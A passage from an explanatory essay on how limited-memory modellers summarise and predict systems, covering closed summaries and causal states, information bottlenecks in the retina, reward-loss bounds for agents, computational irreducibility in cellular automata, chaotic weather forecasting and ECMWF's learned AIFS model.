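Merging rain and snow into "bad" gives a closed summary, meaning that today's category is enough to give the probabilities for tomorrow's, because a nice day follows either with probability 1/4. Merging rain and nice into "no snow" does not, because the probability of snow the next day is 1/4 after rain and 1/2 after a nice day. In the long run, 40 per cent of days are rainy, 40 per cent are snowy and 20 per cent are nice. "Bad or nice" therefore has an entropy of 0.72 bits and "snow or no snow" has 0.97, so the summary that isn't closed keeps more information about the weather.

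A closed summary can still be hard to predict. Knowing whether today's weather is bad or nice leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about which it will be tomorrow, and also knowing whether it rained or snowed would not reduce that uncertainty. A summary that isn't closed may lose very little predictive information. Someone who knows only whether it is snowing today has 0.95 bits of uncertainty about snow tomorrow, compared with 0.92 for someone who knows the full state.

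A summary can also look closed to anyone who sees only the summary. Suppose a shopkeeper never closes two days running, and on every open day tosses a coin to decide whether to close the next day. A neighbour who writes down "open" or "closed" each day can predict tomorrow's entry as well from today's entry as from the whole record. But anyone who saw the coin would know tomorrow's entry. The stricter condition, which *Software in the natural world* (2024) calls strong lumpability, requires every state that fits the present summary to give the same probabilities for the next one. The neighbour's record satisfies only the weaker version, in which the summary forms a Markov chain for at least one set of starting probabilities.

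### The smallest summary that loses nothing

Like most modellers, the neighbour sees only the target's outputs. To predict as well as possible, such a modeller has to remember only which of Crutchfield and Jurgens's classes the past falls into. Each class contains the pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. Computational mechanics, the theory behind these classes, calls them causal states and calls their entropy the statistical complexity. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove that no other summary of the past predicts better, and that any summary that predicts as well has at least as much entropy.

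The causal state gives the same probabilities for the future as the whole past does, and by the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from the past can predict the future better than the past itself. Suppose another summary merges two equally common pasts from different causal states, one followed by a 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. This summary assigns a 1 the same probability, 0.5, after either past, so the uncertainty about the next symbol rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit.

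A rival that predicts as well as the causal states can therefore split them but can't merge parts of different ones. Anyone who knows the rival's state R can then work out the causal state S, so S = g(R) for some function g. Applying a function can't increase entropy, which gives

H(S) = H(g(R)) ≤ H(R)

If the two entropies are equal, the rival's states are just the causal states under other names (ignoring pasts that have zero probability).

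The counter's two summaries, "odd or even" and "below four", each have an entropy of 1 bit at any one moment. As processes, however, "odd or even" has a statistical complexity of 1 bit, while "below four" has a statistical complexity of 3 bits.

A modeller that tracks the causal state doesn't need to keep a record of the past, because the present causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls this property unifilarity. One of Crutchfield and Jurgens's examples is the Even process, a random string in which the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. After an even number of 1s since the last 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after an odd number it is always 1. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to make the best prediction, since a run of 1s can be longer than any fixed-length record.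 But a modeller can predict as well as possible by storing a single bit for whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even.

A predictor may need to store more information than the past and the future share. In the random string without two 0s in a row, the past and the future share only 0.25 bits, but a predictor has to store 0.918 bits. It must remember whether the last symbol was a 0, although this often can't be inferred from the symbols that follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the shared information never exceeds the statistical complexity.

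Causal states are the smallest summary that a modeller can compute from the past, but a device that generates the process may have a smaller memory. Suppose a device with a single hidden switch prints one symbol a second. When the switch is off, the device prints 1 and then turns the switch on with probability 1/2. When the switch is on, the device is equally likely to print 1 and leave the switch on or to print 0 and turn it off.

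The switch is always off just after a 0. After n 1s in a row, it is on with probability n/(n + 1), so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is

n / (2(n + 1))

or 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. Every n gives a different forecast, so a perfect predictor has to count the 1s, however many there are. The process has infinitely many causal states and a statistical complexity of 2.71 bits, although the switch has an entropy of only 1 bit.

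Hayek's conclusion holds for this device, since a perfect predictor needs more memory than its target has. But it needs more only because it can't observe the switch. If it could, 1 bit would be enough. Even without observing the switch, the predictor could stop counting at 20 with almost no loss of accuracy, because long runs are rare and the forecasts for them are nearly the same.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also point out that causal states are the smallest summary for the hardest prediction task, which is predicting futures of every length. A modeller that watched the counter and then had to forecast only whether the next number will be below four could keep just 1 bit.

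Shalizi and Crutchfield's proofs assume that the exact probabilities are known and don't change over time, but a real modeller has to estimate them from limited data. Shalizi and Crutchfield cite a range of algorithms for this, but *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) calls the lack of a general-purpose method the main drawback of the approach.

The name "causal state" can also mislead. According to *Causal blankets* (2020), these states are guaranteed to show what would happen under different circumstances only if the modeller observes the whole system. A modeller that sees only a barometer and the weather might assign falling readings their own causal state because storms often follow them, but pushing the needle down would not cause a storm.

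### A smaller world for testing an AI agent

Engineers can test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it, but a detailed simulation takes a lot of computation. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how far engineers can simplify the simulation without the agent being able to notice.

An agent's interface gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. The tester doesn't need to know the agent's policy, because the interface covers whatever the agent might do. No agent, however intelligent, can distinguish two simulations with the same interface.

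One of their examples is a robot that has a deck of 13 cards but can see only each card's colour. Suppose seven cards are red and six are black, and the robot can either turn over the top card and lay it aside or gather up all the cards and shuffle them. A simulation that tracks every card needs more than six billion states, since there are 13! ≈ 6.2 × 10⁹ possible orders.

The tester can merge two states if, for every action, both have the same probabilities for the next outcome and for moving to each merged group. This condition extends lumpability to include actions and outcomes. Here, the tester merges states whose remaining cards show the same colours in the same order, which leaves 6,434 states.

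Merging can go no further, but a different simulation needs only 56 states. It stores the number of red cards r and black cards b that the robot has seen since the last shuffle, and it chooses the colour of each card only when the robot turns it over. The next card is red with probability

(7 − r) / (13 − r − b)

After three red cards and one black, for example, the probability is 4/9. The robot would see the same colours with the same probabilities if a real deck had been in a fixed order all along.

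Rosas and colleagues have the robot put each card at the back of the deck instead of laying it aside, and wrongly say that these counts are still enough. The colours repeat in the same order every 13 moves, so a robot that remembered the order could predict every card and would soon notice if a simulation stored only the counts.

Merging states does not always produce the smallest model. Rosas and colleagues show that a tester can often shrink the model further by allowing some "probabilities" to be negative, as long as they still add up to 1. For example, suppose two boxes each contain a red or a black ball. The robot can press one of four buttons to choose the colours, and can then open one box, after which both balls become red.

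An ordinary simulation needs four states, one for each combination of colours. But the tester can leave out "both black" and replace it with a mixture of the other three:

(red, black) + (black, red) − (red, red)

In this mixture, the probability of red is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 in the left box and 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 in the right box, which is correct for two black balls. The tester can calculate the right probability for anything the robot might see. But if the robot does something strange, the tester can't use the model to find out what was in the boxes at that moment, because it assigns "both red" a probability of −1. Rosas and colleagues prove that reductions of this kind always reach the smallest possible number of states, but they know of no general algorithm for finding the smallest model with ordinary probabilities. A tester who wants the least memory may therefore have to accept a model whose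 states don't describe any possible situation.

A tester who wants to know what an agent could learn would naturally use the version of causal states that includes actions. This version merges two histories if they give the same outcome probabilities for every future sequence of actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that every model an agent could compute from its own history reduces to this one by merging states. For the deck, its states are the 56 pairs of counts. For the device with the hidden switch, it has infinitely many states, although the tester could run the device with two. A tester who wants to trace a bad outcome to its origin may need a different model, because not every model can run backwards.

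The guarantee covers only what reaches the agent. If the robot could knock over a vase that its sensors don't detect, a simulation reduced to the robot's interface might leave out the vase, and the test would not reveal the damage. The tester can fix this by adding the vase to the list of outcomes, but then the simulation has to keep track of it.

### Targets with no small closed summary

*On the Rate of Information Loss in Memoryless Systems* (2013) notes the well-known fact that a function of a Markov process need not itself be Markov. Functions that are Markov can be rare. For the counter, only four of the 4,140 ways to divide its eight positions into groups are closed. These are the full position, the remainder after division by four, whether the position is odd or even, and the useless summary that puts all eight positions in one group.

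The days of the week are harder to simplify, because seven is a prime number. Of the 877 ways to group them, only two are closed, meaning that today's group always determines tomorrow's. One keeps all seven days separate, and the other puts them all in a single group. Even to predict only whether each future day falls on a weekend, an agent has to know exactly which day it is today.

The number of bits needed to predict something perfectly can be a poor guide to how often a model with fewer bits will be wrong. A counter with 30 binary digits has about a billion positions, and predicting its first digit without error takes all 30 bits. But a modeller that remembers only the first digit and always guesses "no change" is wrong twice in each cycle of about a billion steps. If someone instead marked half the positions at random, a modeller that knew only whether the current position was marked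 would be wrong about whether the next one was marked roughly half the time.

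## What each lost bit costs

Most modellers can't keep every relevant detail, so they must accept some errors. How many errors a lost bit causes depends on which bit it is, as the two versions of the 30-digit counter show. But information theory also sets a lower limit on errors, whichever details the modeller keeps.

### The fewest bits for a given error

To find this limit, someone first has to choose a distortion, a numerical measure d(x, y) of how bad it is for the model to give y when the target is x. It could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or the square of an error in degrees. The rate-distortion function is then

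R(D) = the smallest I(X;Y) for which the average of d(X,Y) is at most D

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that no storage method with an average distortion of D can use fewer than R(D) bits per item. He also proved that methods handling many items together can come as close to R(D) as one likes.

For a record of fair coin tosses, with a distortion of 1 for each wrong toss, the function is

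R(D) = 1 − H(D)

for D up to ½, where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. To see why, take a record in which a share D of the tosses is wrong. Adding a list of the errors would turn it into a perfect record, which takes 1 bit a toss. The list takes at most H(D) bits a toss, like the list of exceptions to Dennett's bars, so the faulty record must supply at least the other 1 − H(D).

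H(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so a modeller that accepts errors in 11 per cent of tosses needs only half the bits. A cruder method, recording every second toss and guessing the rest, would also halve the memory but get 25 per cent of tosses wrong.

A modeller can improve on the crude method by describing tosses in batches. With 1 bit per batch of three, it could record the first toss and guess the other two, which gets one toss in three wrong on average. If it instead records which side came up more often and assumes that all three tosses landed that way, it makes no errors for two of the eight possible batches and one error for each of the other six, so only one toss in four is wrong. Larger batches reduce the errors further, but the modeller has to wait for the whole batch and then search for the best short description of it. For 1,000 tosses at half a bit each, there are 2^500 descriptions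 to choose from.

The first bits a modeller discards add the least error. A perfect record of 100 coin tosses takes 100 bits. Discarding the first 8 adds about one error, while discarding the last 8 adds about 17. In general, if the modeller always uses the best method, each bit it discards raises the average distortion by at least as much as the one before. This is because a modeller can use one method for some items and another for the rest, so on a graph of distortion against bits kept, the lowest achievable distortion never lies above a straight line between two methods. A modeller slightly too small to record its target perfectly may therefore do almost as well as one that is large enough.

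### Compressing the past to predict the future

A modeller may not know in advance which errors will matter, and so cannot choose a distortion. The information bottleneck method judges a summary by how much it reveals about the future instead. If Z is the summary, the modeller chooses it to minimise

I(past; Z) − β I(Z; future)

The first term is the number of bits Z keeps about the past, and the second rewards the bits it provides about the future. The number β is the most bits about the past worth keeping to gain one bit about the future. If β is 1 or less, the modeller can't do better than storing nothing, because by the data-processing inequality Z can't contain more information about the future than about the past. As β rises, the best summary keeps more, and for very large β it approaches the causal states, which keep all the information the past provides about the future.

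Plotting the best summary for each value of β gives a curve that shows the most information a modeller can have about the future for each amount it keeps about the past. A summary below the curve keeps more information about the past than it needs to predict the future as well as it does.

Suppose a night watchman wants to predict whether each of two doors will be open a minute from now. Each door is open half the time. In any minute, the front door has a 1 per cent chance of opening or closing, and the back door has a 20 per cent chance. Remembering either door's current state takes 1 bit, but the front door's state gives 0.92 bits of information about its state a minute later, while the back door's gives only 0.28. If the watchman can remember only one door, he should choose the front. Remembering the back door as well would add much less information.

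### How close a retina comes

The retina's output cells, the ganglion cells, send the brain far less information than the light entering the eye contains. In *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013), Palmer, Marre and colleagues measured how close groups of these cells come to the bottleneck curve. They pressed a piece of retina from a larval tiger salamander onto an array of 252 electrodes and recorded from 53 identified cells. On a screen, they showed the retina a dark bar that moved as if a spring pulled it towards the centre while random kicks disturbed it, so its motion was only partly predictable. They then noted which cells fired in each sixtieth of a second.

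In this small world, the bar's present position and velocity contain all the information from the past that helps predict its future. Knowing both exactly would take infinitely many bits, so a limited number has to be divided between them. Palmer and colleagues describe two ways to divide 0.42 bits. Recording position more accurately provides 0.40 bits about the bar's motion a sixtieth of a second later, compared with only 0.18 when velocity is recorded more accurately. Because they had generated the motion themselves, using random kicks with a bell-curve distribution, they could calculate the best division for any number of bits and draw the whole curve.

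To measure what the cells revealed about the future, the researchers needed the same future to follow many different pasts. They searched a simulated path of ten million steps for stretches that ended in the same way, and joined 100 different pasts to each of 30 futures. If the cells' responses before the join differed depending on which future followed, the cells must have been responding to something predictive.

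One group of five cells captured 0.11 bits about the past. That much information can provide at most 0.097 bits about the future, and the group reached 0.98 ± 0.39 of that maximum. Palmer and colleagues found that each of the 53 cells belonged to at least one group that lay close to the curve.

These results are suggestive, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the group of five could easily have been at 60 or 70 per cent of the maximum. Any given cell also belongs to 270,725 possible groups of five, and with errors of this size some would look nearly optimal by luck. Palmer and colleagues did not expect every group to be efficient, because the brain may read only certain groups together, but the recording doesn't show which.

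Studies of other animals and models suggest the same conclusion. *Maximally efficient prediction in the early fly visual system* (2021) finds that a network of visual cells in the fly is close to the bottleneck limit for predicting its own input 10 milliseconds after an evasive manoeuvre begins. In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated retina on nature films, either to reconstruct the present frame or to predict one about a tenth of a second ahead. The predicting version matched recordings from several species more closely. It also needed a penalty for using energy; without it, its cells responded to broad, indistinct areas of the image. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that efficient compression of the present may also have shaped the retina.

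The salamander may still know little about where the bar is going. This group of cells lies on the curve, so it wastes little of the information it keeps, but it keeps very little and provides only a tenth of a bit about the bar's future. The retina had also been removed from the animal, so the experiment could not test whether a salamander would use the information. Sederberg, MacLean and Palmer (2017) point out in *Learning to read out predictive information in early visual processing* that cells further along the visual pathway have to learn how to extract it.

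Palmer and colleagues did show that extracting this information need not be hard. Four cells can produce 16 patterns of firing and silence, so there are 65,536 possible rules for which patterns make a further cell fire. They tried every rule on 150 groups of four cells. On average, the best rule's one-bit output kept 82 per cent of the information that a group's present pattern gave about its next one. A rule that added up weighted inputs and fired above a threshold did almost as well, and a cell using it would not need independent access to the bar.

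### Guessers that have to earn a living

A modeller with some foresight may still not have enough of it to live on. Seoane and Solé (2018), in *Information theory, predictability and the emergence of complex life*, simulated this problem with small predictors called guessers, which live in strings of random bits. A guesser of size n lands at a random place in a string of m bits and predicts the next n bits one at a time. Each guess costs c and each correct guess earns r, so the guesser makes a profit, and survives, if its share of correct guesses is above

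α = c/r

A guesser's whole model is a pattern of n bits. The first is the most common bit in the string, the second is the bit that most often follows the first, and so on. After a wrong guess, the guesser goes back to the start of its pattern.

On the string 11011010, with its end joined to its beginning, a guesser of size 1 always guesses 1 and is right 62.5 per cent of the time. A guesser of size 2 uses the pattern 10, because three of the five 1s come before a 0. Its first guess is right from five of the eight possible starting places and its second from six, so it is right 68.75 per cent of the time. If α is 0.65, only the larger guesser survives.

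A guesser can predict random bits better than chance because its pattern comes from the particular string it lives in. In a short random string, one bit is usually somewhat more common than the other. A guesser of size 1 is right about 57 per cent of the time in strings of 30 bits and 54 per cent in strings of 100, so when α is 0.55 it can live in the shorter strings but not the longer ones. A guesser with a longer pattern can exploit more regularities. A string of 30 bits contains at most 30 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit sequences, so the first few bits of a sequence often settle the next one. This advantage shrinks as the string grows, and in an infinitely long string every guesser is right half the time.

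Seoane and Solé conclude that whenever α is above one half, there are environments in which larger guessers survive and smaller ones can't. This result is partly built into the model, since every guesser loses the same amount per guess and nothing for finding or storing a longer pattern. Guessers also start with a nearly optimal pattern and never have to learn it.

Their simulations of competition are more informative because they put larger guessers at a disadvantage. Guessers of sizes 1 to 4 competed for 100 places, and larger ones had to save more before they could reproduce. In short strings the small guessers took over, because the larger ones' extra accuracy didn't make up for their slower reproduction. In longer strings the larger guessers won. A model much smaller than its environment can therefore be the best one if its mistakes do little enough harm.

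In a sequel, *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, Seoane and Solé (2019) let guessers of sizes 1 to 10 compete in strings of 30 bits. As α rose from 0.5, the average size of the survivors increased until the environment became too harsh for any of them and the population collapsed. Seoane and Solé also added parasites, which live by predicting a guesser's stored pattern or its behaviour and take some of its earnings. A guesser can starve its parasite by flipping some of its own guesses at random, though this makes it worse at predicting the string. Flipping helps only when the parasite takes a moderate share, because a parasite that takes very little dies anyway, and one that takes a lot can survive even on a host that behaves randomly.

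### What errors do to decisions

The guessers earn the same for every correct bit, but for most agents some errors matter much more than others. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) defines an information state as a summary that keeps everything an agent needs for its decisions. Given the agent's action, this summary predicts the expected reward as accurately as the agent's full history would. It is also closed, meaning that it predicts its own next value just as accurately.

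An agent that plans with an information state does as well as one that plans with its entire history, even if the summary doesn't help predict what the agent will see next. For example, a robot in a room with a television showing static can leave the picture out of its summary if none of its rewards depend on the picture. Subramanian and colleagues also prove that if a summary has the two properties only approximately, the agent's loss of reward is bounded.

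Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, derive an explicit bound of this kind for agents that model only their own surroundings. In their example, a rover drives towards a site on another planet, and a satellite sometimes sends it a plan that makes its next step more likely to succeed. The satellite has its own battery and other work to manage, but the rover needs to predict only whether a plan will come. Let h be the number of steps, R the largest reward or penalty in one step, and ε the largest error in the predicted probabilities after any history, added up over the possible outcomes. Then

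loss ≤ 2h²Rε

The reward at stake is at most hR, so an error of ε at one step can change a plan's apparent value by at most εhR. Over h steps, this adds up to at most h²Rε. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may both overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one.

The bound is loose. Suppose there are ten steps, with rewards between −1 and 1, and the rover predicts 51 per cent where the true probability is 50. Then ε is 0.02 and the bound is 4. If the rover predicts 55 per cent, the bound is 20, which is the most it could lose in any case.

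### Learning in an environment too complex to represent

So far the agent has had a model from the start. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) studies an agent that must learn how to act while keeping only a small summary of its history. A fixed rule computes the next summary from the current one, the action and the new observation. Many practical agents instead revise such rules as they learn. For each combination of summary and action, the agent in the paper stores one estimate of future reward. It inflates the estimates for actions it has rarely tried, which leads it to try them, and it plans further ahead as it gains experience.

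The environment can be anything that accepts a finite set of actions and returns a finite set of observations. It may have infinitely many states, it need not restart, and the agent doesn't have to know how long it will run. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent must be able to calculate them from its summary, its action and its next observation.

Two quantities then determine how well the agent does: the distortion Δ and the averaging time τ. Histories with the same summary can differ in the best total reward still available after a given action, with later rewards counting for less. The distortion Δ is the largest such difference for any summary and action, over all sufficiently long planning horizons. The averaging time τ measures how long it takes to judge the best policy that uses only the summary. From any starting history, that policy's expected average reward over T steps must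 be within τ/T of its long-run average.

With S summaries and A actions, the agent's average loss per step over T steps, compared with the best possible policy of any kind, is at most

4Δ + (120√(SA log(2T²)) + 5τ) / T^(1/5)

plus terms that shrink faster. The number of states in the environment does not appear. As T grows, everything except 4Δ goes to zero, so the distortion limits the final loss while S, A and τ limit the time needed to approach it. No agent restricted to the summary could have a much better general guarantee, because in some environments even the best policy of that kind loses at least Δ.

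The environment's complexity can still affect the agent through Δ and τ. In a richer environment, two histories with the same summary can differ in more ways, and a policy takes longer to judge if its effects take longer to appear. Dong and colleagues prove that complexity does no harm beyond these effects.

In the test, the agent runs a simulated service station with room for one customer, who pays $1 on arrival. Slow service is free but has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. Fast service always finishes in one step and costs $0.50. New customers are much less likely to come if any of the last dozen waited longer than one step. The agent's summary is a single bit that records whether a customer is present.

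Always choosing slow service earns about $0.09 a step, while always choosing fast service earns $0.50. A simpler learner that occasionally tried fast service would gain almost nothing from it, because one slow job in twelve is enough to drive customers away. Dong and colleagues' agent eventually did better than always choosing slow service, even though its summary doesn't include the station's reputation.

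The guarantee does not explain this success. After one slow job, the station needs a dozen quick ones to recover its reputation, losing roughly $50 in business. Two histories with the same one-bit summary can therefore differ in value by about $50, and the bound allows a loss of four times that on every step, far more than the station could lose. The summary works because fast service is best whatever the reputation, so the agent needs to know only which action is better, not how much money it will make. Even with no distortion, the bound for two summaries and two actions is uninformative until the agent has taken about 4 × 10^16 steps, which would take over a billion years at one step a second. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are usually very weak and value them mainly for qualitative insight.

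### Rare errors

Both bounds on lost reward depend on the worst-case error, but training usually reduces the average error, partly because nobody can check every possible history. Congeduti and colleagues accept that their own method has this gap, and argue that in many problems a low average error will also mean a low maximum. This is plausible when errors are spread fairly evenly, but not when the situations that lose the most reward are rare.

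Suppose a driver's model of the road doesn't distinguish dry mornings from icy ones, and one morning in 1,000 is icy. Driving fast saves time worth £1 on a dry morning and costs £10,000 on an icy one. The model's prediction of a dry road is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but driving fast loses about £9 a morning on average.

Knowing whether there is ice would remove only 0.011 bits of uncertainty a morning. A modeller that ranks details by how much they improve prediction, in bits, would drop this one early, and a predictor trained to reduce its average error would gain almost nothing by learning to recognise ice. If the modeller measured distortion in pounds instead, ice would be one of the first details it kept. But someone has to know about the £10,000 to measure distortion that way, and there is a 61 per cent chance that a trial of 500 mornings would include no ice.

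An average can also mislead when it is correct and in the right units. If ice came only once in ten million mornings, driving fast would be better on average, but a driver who died in a crash would get none of the later gains. Dong and colleagues' guarantee excludes cases like this because it depends on the averaging time τ, the time a policy needs to get close to its long-run average reward from every possible history. If one of those histories ends with the agent destroyed and receiving no further reward, no finite τ is large enough for any policy that otherwise receives some, and the bound no longer limits the loss.

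## When computing time is the obstacle

The driver's model lacked one piece of information, whether the road was icy. But a modeller can know the target's exact state and every rule the target follows, and still fail because it doesn't have time to work out what the target will do.

Researchers often study this problem with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 of these "elementary" rules.

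To find the colour of one cell after t steps, a modeller can work forward from the 2t + 1 starting cells that might affect it. This takes

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2t − 1) = t²

updates, or 10^12 for a million steps. The automaton updates all its cells at once, so a modeller that updates one cell at a time has to make a million updates for each of the automaton's steps just to keep up.

Some rules allow a much quicker method. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. From a random start, the pattern looks random at every step, but running the rule for 2^k steps has the same effect as applying it once to the cells 2^k places to the left and right. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps can replace a million steps, and the final colour of a cell depends on only 2^7 = 128 starting cells.

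### Systems with no shortcut

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram proposed in the 1980s that many systems have no such shortcut. He called a system computationally irreducible if no method of finding its state after t steps is substantially faster than running it for t steps. According to *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004), he suggested that people find complex things so hard to model because such systems occur in nature.

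Much of this is conjecture. After numerical experiments, Wolfram hypothesised that most automata with random-looking or intricate behaviour are irreducible. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that he doesn't seem to take a position on whether no shortcut exists or merely none is known. The difference matters because Rule 90 has a shortcut, though anyone judging it by its appearance would have expected none.

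Rule 110 is the best-understood hard case. It is universal, which means it can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right starting row. As a result, no algorithm can tell, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. But this result concerns an unlimited number of steps, and by itself it doesn't rule out a quick way to find the state after a million steps.

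Rule 110 has no shortcut that is as powerful as the one for rule 90 and works from every starting row. Some computations are provably slow for every program, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that rule 110 can imitate any computation with only a polynomial slowdown. Such a shortcut would therefore make the slow computations quick, which is impossible. Smaller savings, or large ones from particular starting rows, could still exist.

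Irreducibility is itself hard to define. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that it is too fragile to require that the only way to reach step n is through all the earlier steps, because a program that passed through slightly different steps would then stop the system from counting as irreducible, even if it saved no time. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) give a precise meaning to following nearly the same path. They prove that if a system meets their definition, no computation of its nth state can be faster than simulating it. Applying the theorem to a particular system requires first proving that the system meets the definition.

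A modeller can also use memory to gain a limited speed-up. It could store a table of the results of ten steps for every possible stretch of 30 cells, and then advance ten cells by ten steps with each look-up. The table would have 2^30 entries, about a billion. Wolfram calls speed-ups of this sort "superficial reducibility", and a modeller with little memory can't use many of them.

### Predictable summaries of irreducible systems

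Israeli and Goldenfeld replied that scientists hardly ever want the full state of a complex system. They looked for closed summaries of all 256 elementary rules. Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and gives each block a colour according to its contents. The summary works if the colours then follow a cellular automaton of their own. If A is one step of the original rule, B is one step of the new one and P is the summary, then every starting row a must satisfy

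P(A^(Nt)(a)) = B^t(P(a))

Running the full system for Nt steps and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and then running the smaller system for t steps.

The number of possible summaries grows extremely fast with block size. Blocks of four cells have 65,534 two-colour summaries (leaving out the two that make every block the same colour), and blocks of five have more than four billion. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) reports a search of every two-colour summary for blocks of up to four cells. For larger blocks, the method was to merge two possible block contents, then merge any others needed to keep the summary closed.

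Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. They failed on the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of these that swap left with right, black with white, or both. They suspected that the cause was limited computing power rather than a real barrier.

Rule 146 shows how a random-looking system can have a predictable summary. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if all three cells are black, or if one of its neighbours is the only black cell of the three. The summary treats a block of three cells as black only if all three are black. Three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, and so from nine in a row three steps earlier. A block is therefore black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black three steps earlier. The summary thus follows rule 128, under which black regions shrink from both ends.

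Changing a few starting cells under rule 146 can alter the pattern over an ever-wider area. But the summary stays the same as long as the same blocks are all black before and after the change. An irreducible system can likewise have a predictable summary, because the details that take so long to work out may never affect the feature the summary records.

The feature may not be very interesting. If the starting colours are random, one block in eight is all black at first, one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six, so the summary is soon "not all black" nearly everywhere. For rule 110, the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible, the simplest summary is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so a summary that records only whether each block of five cells is 01010 is always "no" after the first step. The same kind of summary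 works for rules 18, 54 and 126.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also found less drastic summaries of rule 110, but these save little memory. With blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible contents, which reduces the memory for a block from 12 bits to about 11.5. They got a better result from a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, who had left part of its rule unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld made cells keep their colour in the unspecified cases, they found a four-colour summary that tracks three kinds of lasting structure, though nothing ever moves in this summary either.

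A simple construction shows that irreducibility doesn't prevent a useful summary from being predictable. If each cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, the combined system is at least as hard to predict in full as rule 110. But anyone who needs only the digits can ignore the letters and predict the digits from rule 128 alone. Whether a particular summary is predictable has to be determined case by case.

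The 2006 paper conjectures that almost every automaton has a closed summary if the blocks are large enough. In random samples of 10,000 rules, the share with at least one block pattern that eventually can't occur approached 100 per cent as the blocks grew. But each such pattern guarantees only a trivial summary like the one for 01010. Israeli and Goldenfeld also required every prediction to be exact, whereas many useful summaries, such as the pressure of a gas, are not quite closed.

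### Why better measurements buy so little time

The modeller of a cellular automaton can know the starting row exactly. Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and in a chaotic system small errors in the starting state grow roughly exponentially. If errors double every two days, a forecast that starts with an error e reaches the largest acceptable error E after

T = 2 log₂(E/e) days

Each extra bit of accuracy about the starting state extends the forecast by two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate provide about 10 more bits, which adds about 20 days, and a millionfold improvement adds about 40. Extending the forecast by a year would take measurements some 10^55 times as accurate.

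Using the extra accuracy also takes more computing. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid gives eight times as many points and usually requires time steps half as long, so the simulation takes 16 times as much computing. Even if the finer grid halved the starting error, it would add only two days to the forecast.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may be predictable for less time than this calculation suggests, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. An unmeasured gust can spoil the forecast of a thundercloud within about an hour, while an error in a thundercloud takes longer to spoil the forecast of a storm system. Measuring ever smaller features therefore extends the forecast by less and less.

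Suppose errors take five days to spread from features half the size of a large weather system to the system itself, and that each step down to features half as large takes 0.63 times as long as the one before, a ratio that comes from a standard theory of turbulence. The total can then never exceed

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

A network that resolved four of these steps would allow forecasts about 11.4 days ahead. A network that resolved features a thousand times smaller, which is ten more halvings, would add only about two days instead of 20. The limit depends on how the atmosphere's energy is spread over features of different sizes. With a different spread, every step would take equally long, so each halving would again add the same amount of time.

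Chaos limits how far ahead a modeller can forecast a system's detailed state, but a forecast of its broader behaviour can stay accurate for longer. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a chaotic system that settles into one of two regions and then moves unpredictably within it. A modeller may be able to predict which region the system will settle into without knowing where in that region it will be at a given time.

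### Weather models that learn a shortcut

Physical weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of motion step by step. Since 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run AIFS alongside its own physical model. AIFS learned from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to a later one. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version producing single forecasts became fully operational in February 2025. A version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts, to show the range of possible outcomes, followed in July.

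According to ECMWF, the 51-forecast version runs more than ten times as fast as the physical system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. One forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor, according to its user guide. These figures don't include training the model. AIFS also uses a coarser grid, with points about 31 km apart instead of 9 km, and the physical system still supplies its starting state. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (late 2026) describes an experimental alternative that works directly from observations.

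The learned model is often more accurate too. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, from ECMWF, reports improvements of up to 25 per cent over the physical system. It also reports better forecasts for much of the upper air, but worse ones higher up, such as for temperature at 100 hectopascals (about 16 km). The second version of AIFS, from 2026, added ocean waves. Its single forecasts of waves are substantially better than the physical model's in the medium range, according to *Significant update to ECMWF's key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS*, a release on the AlphaGalileo site.

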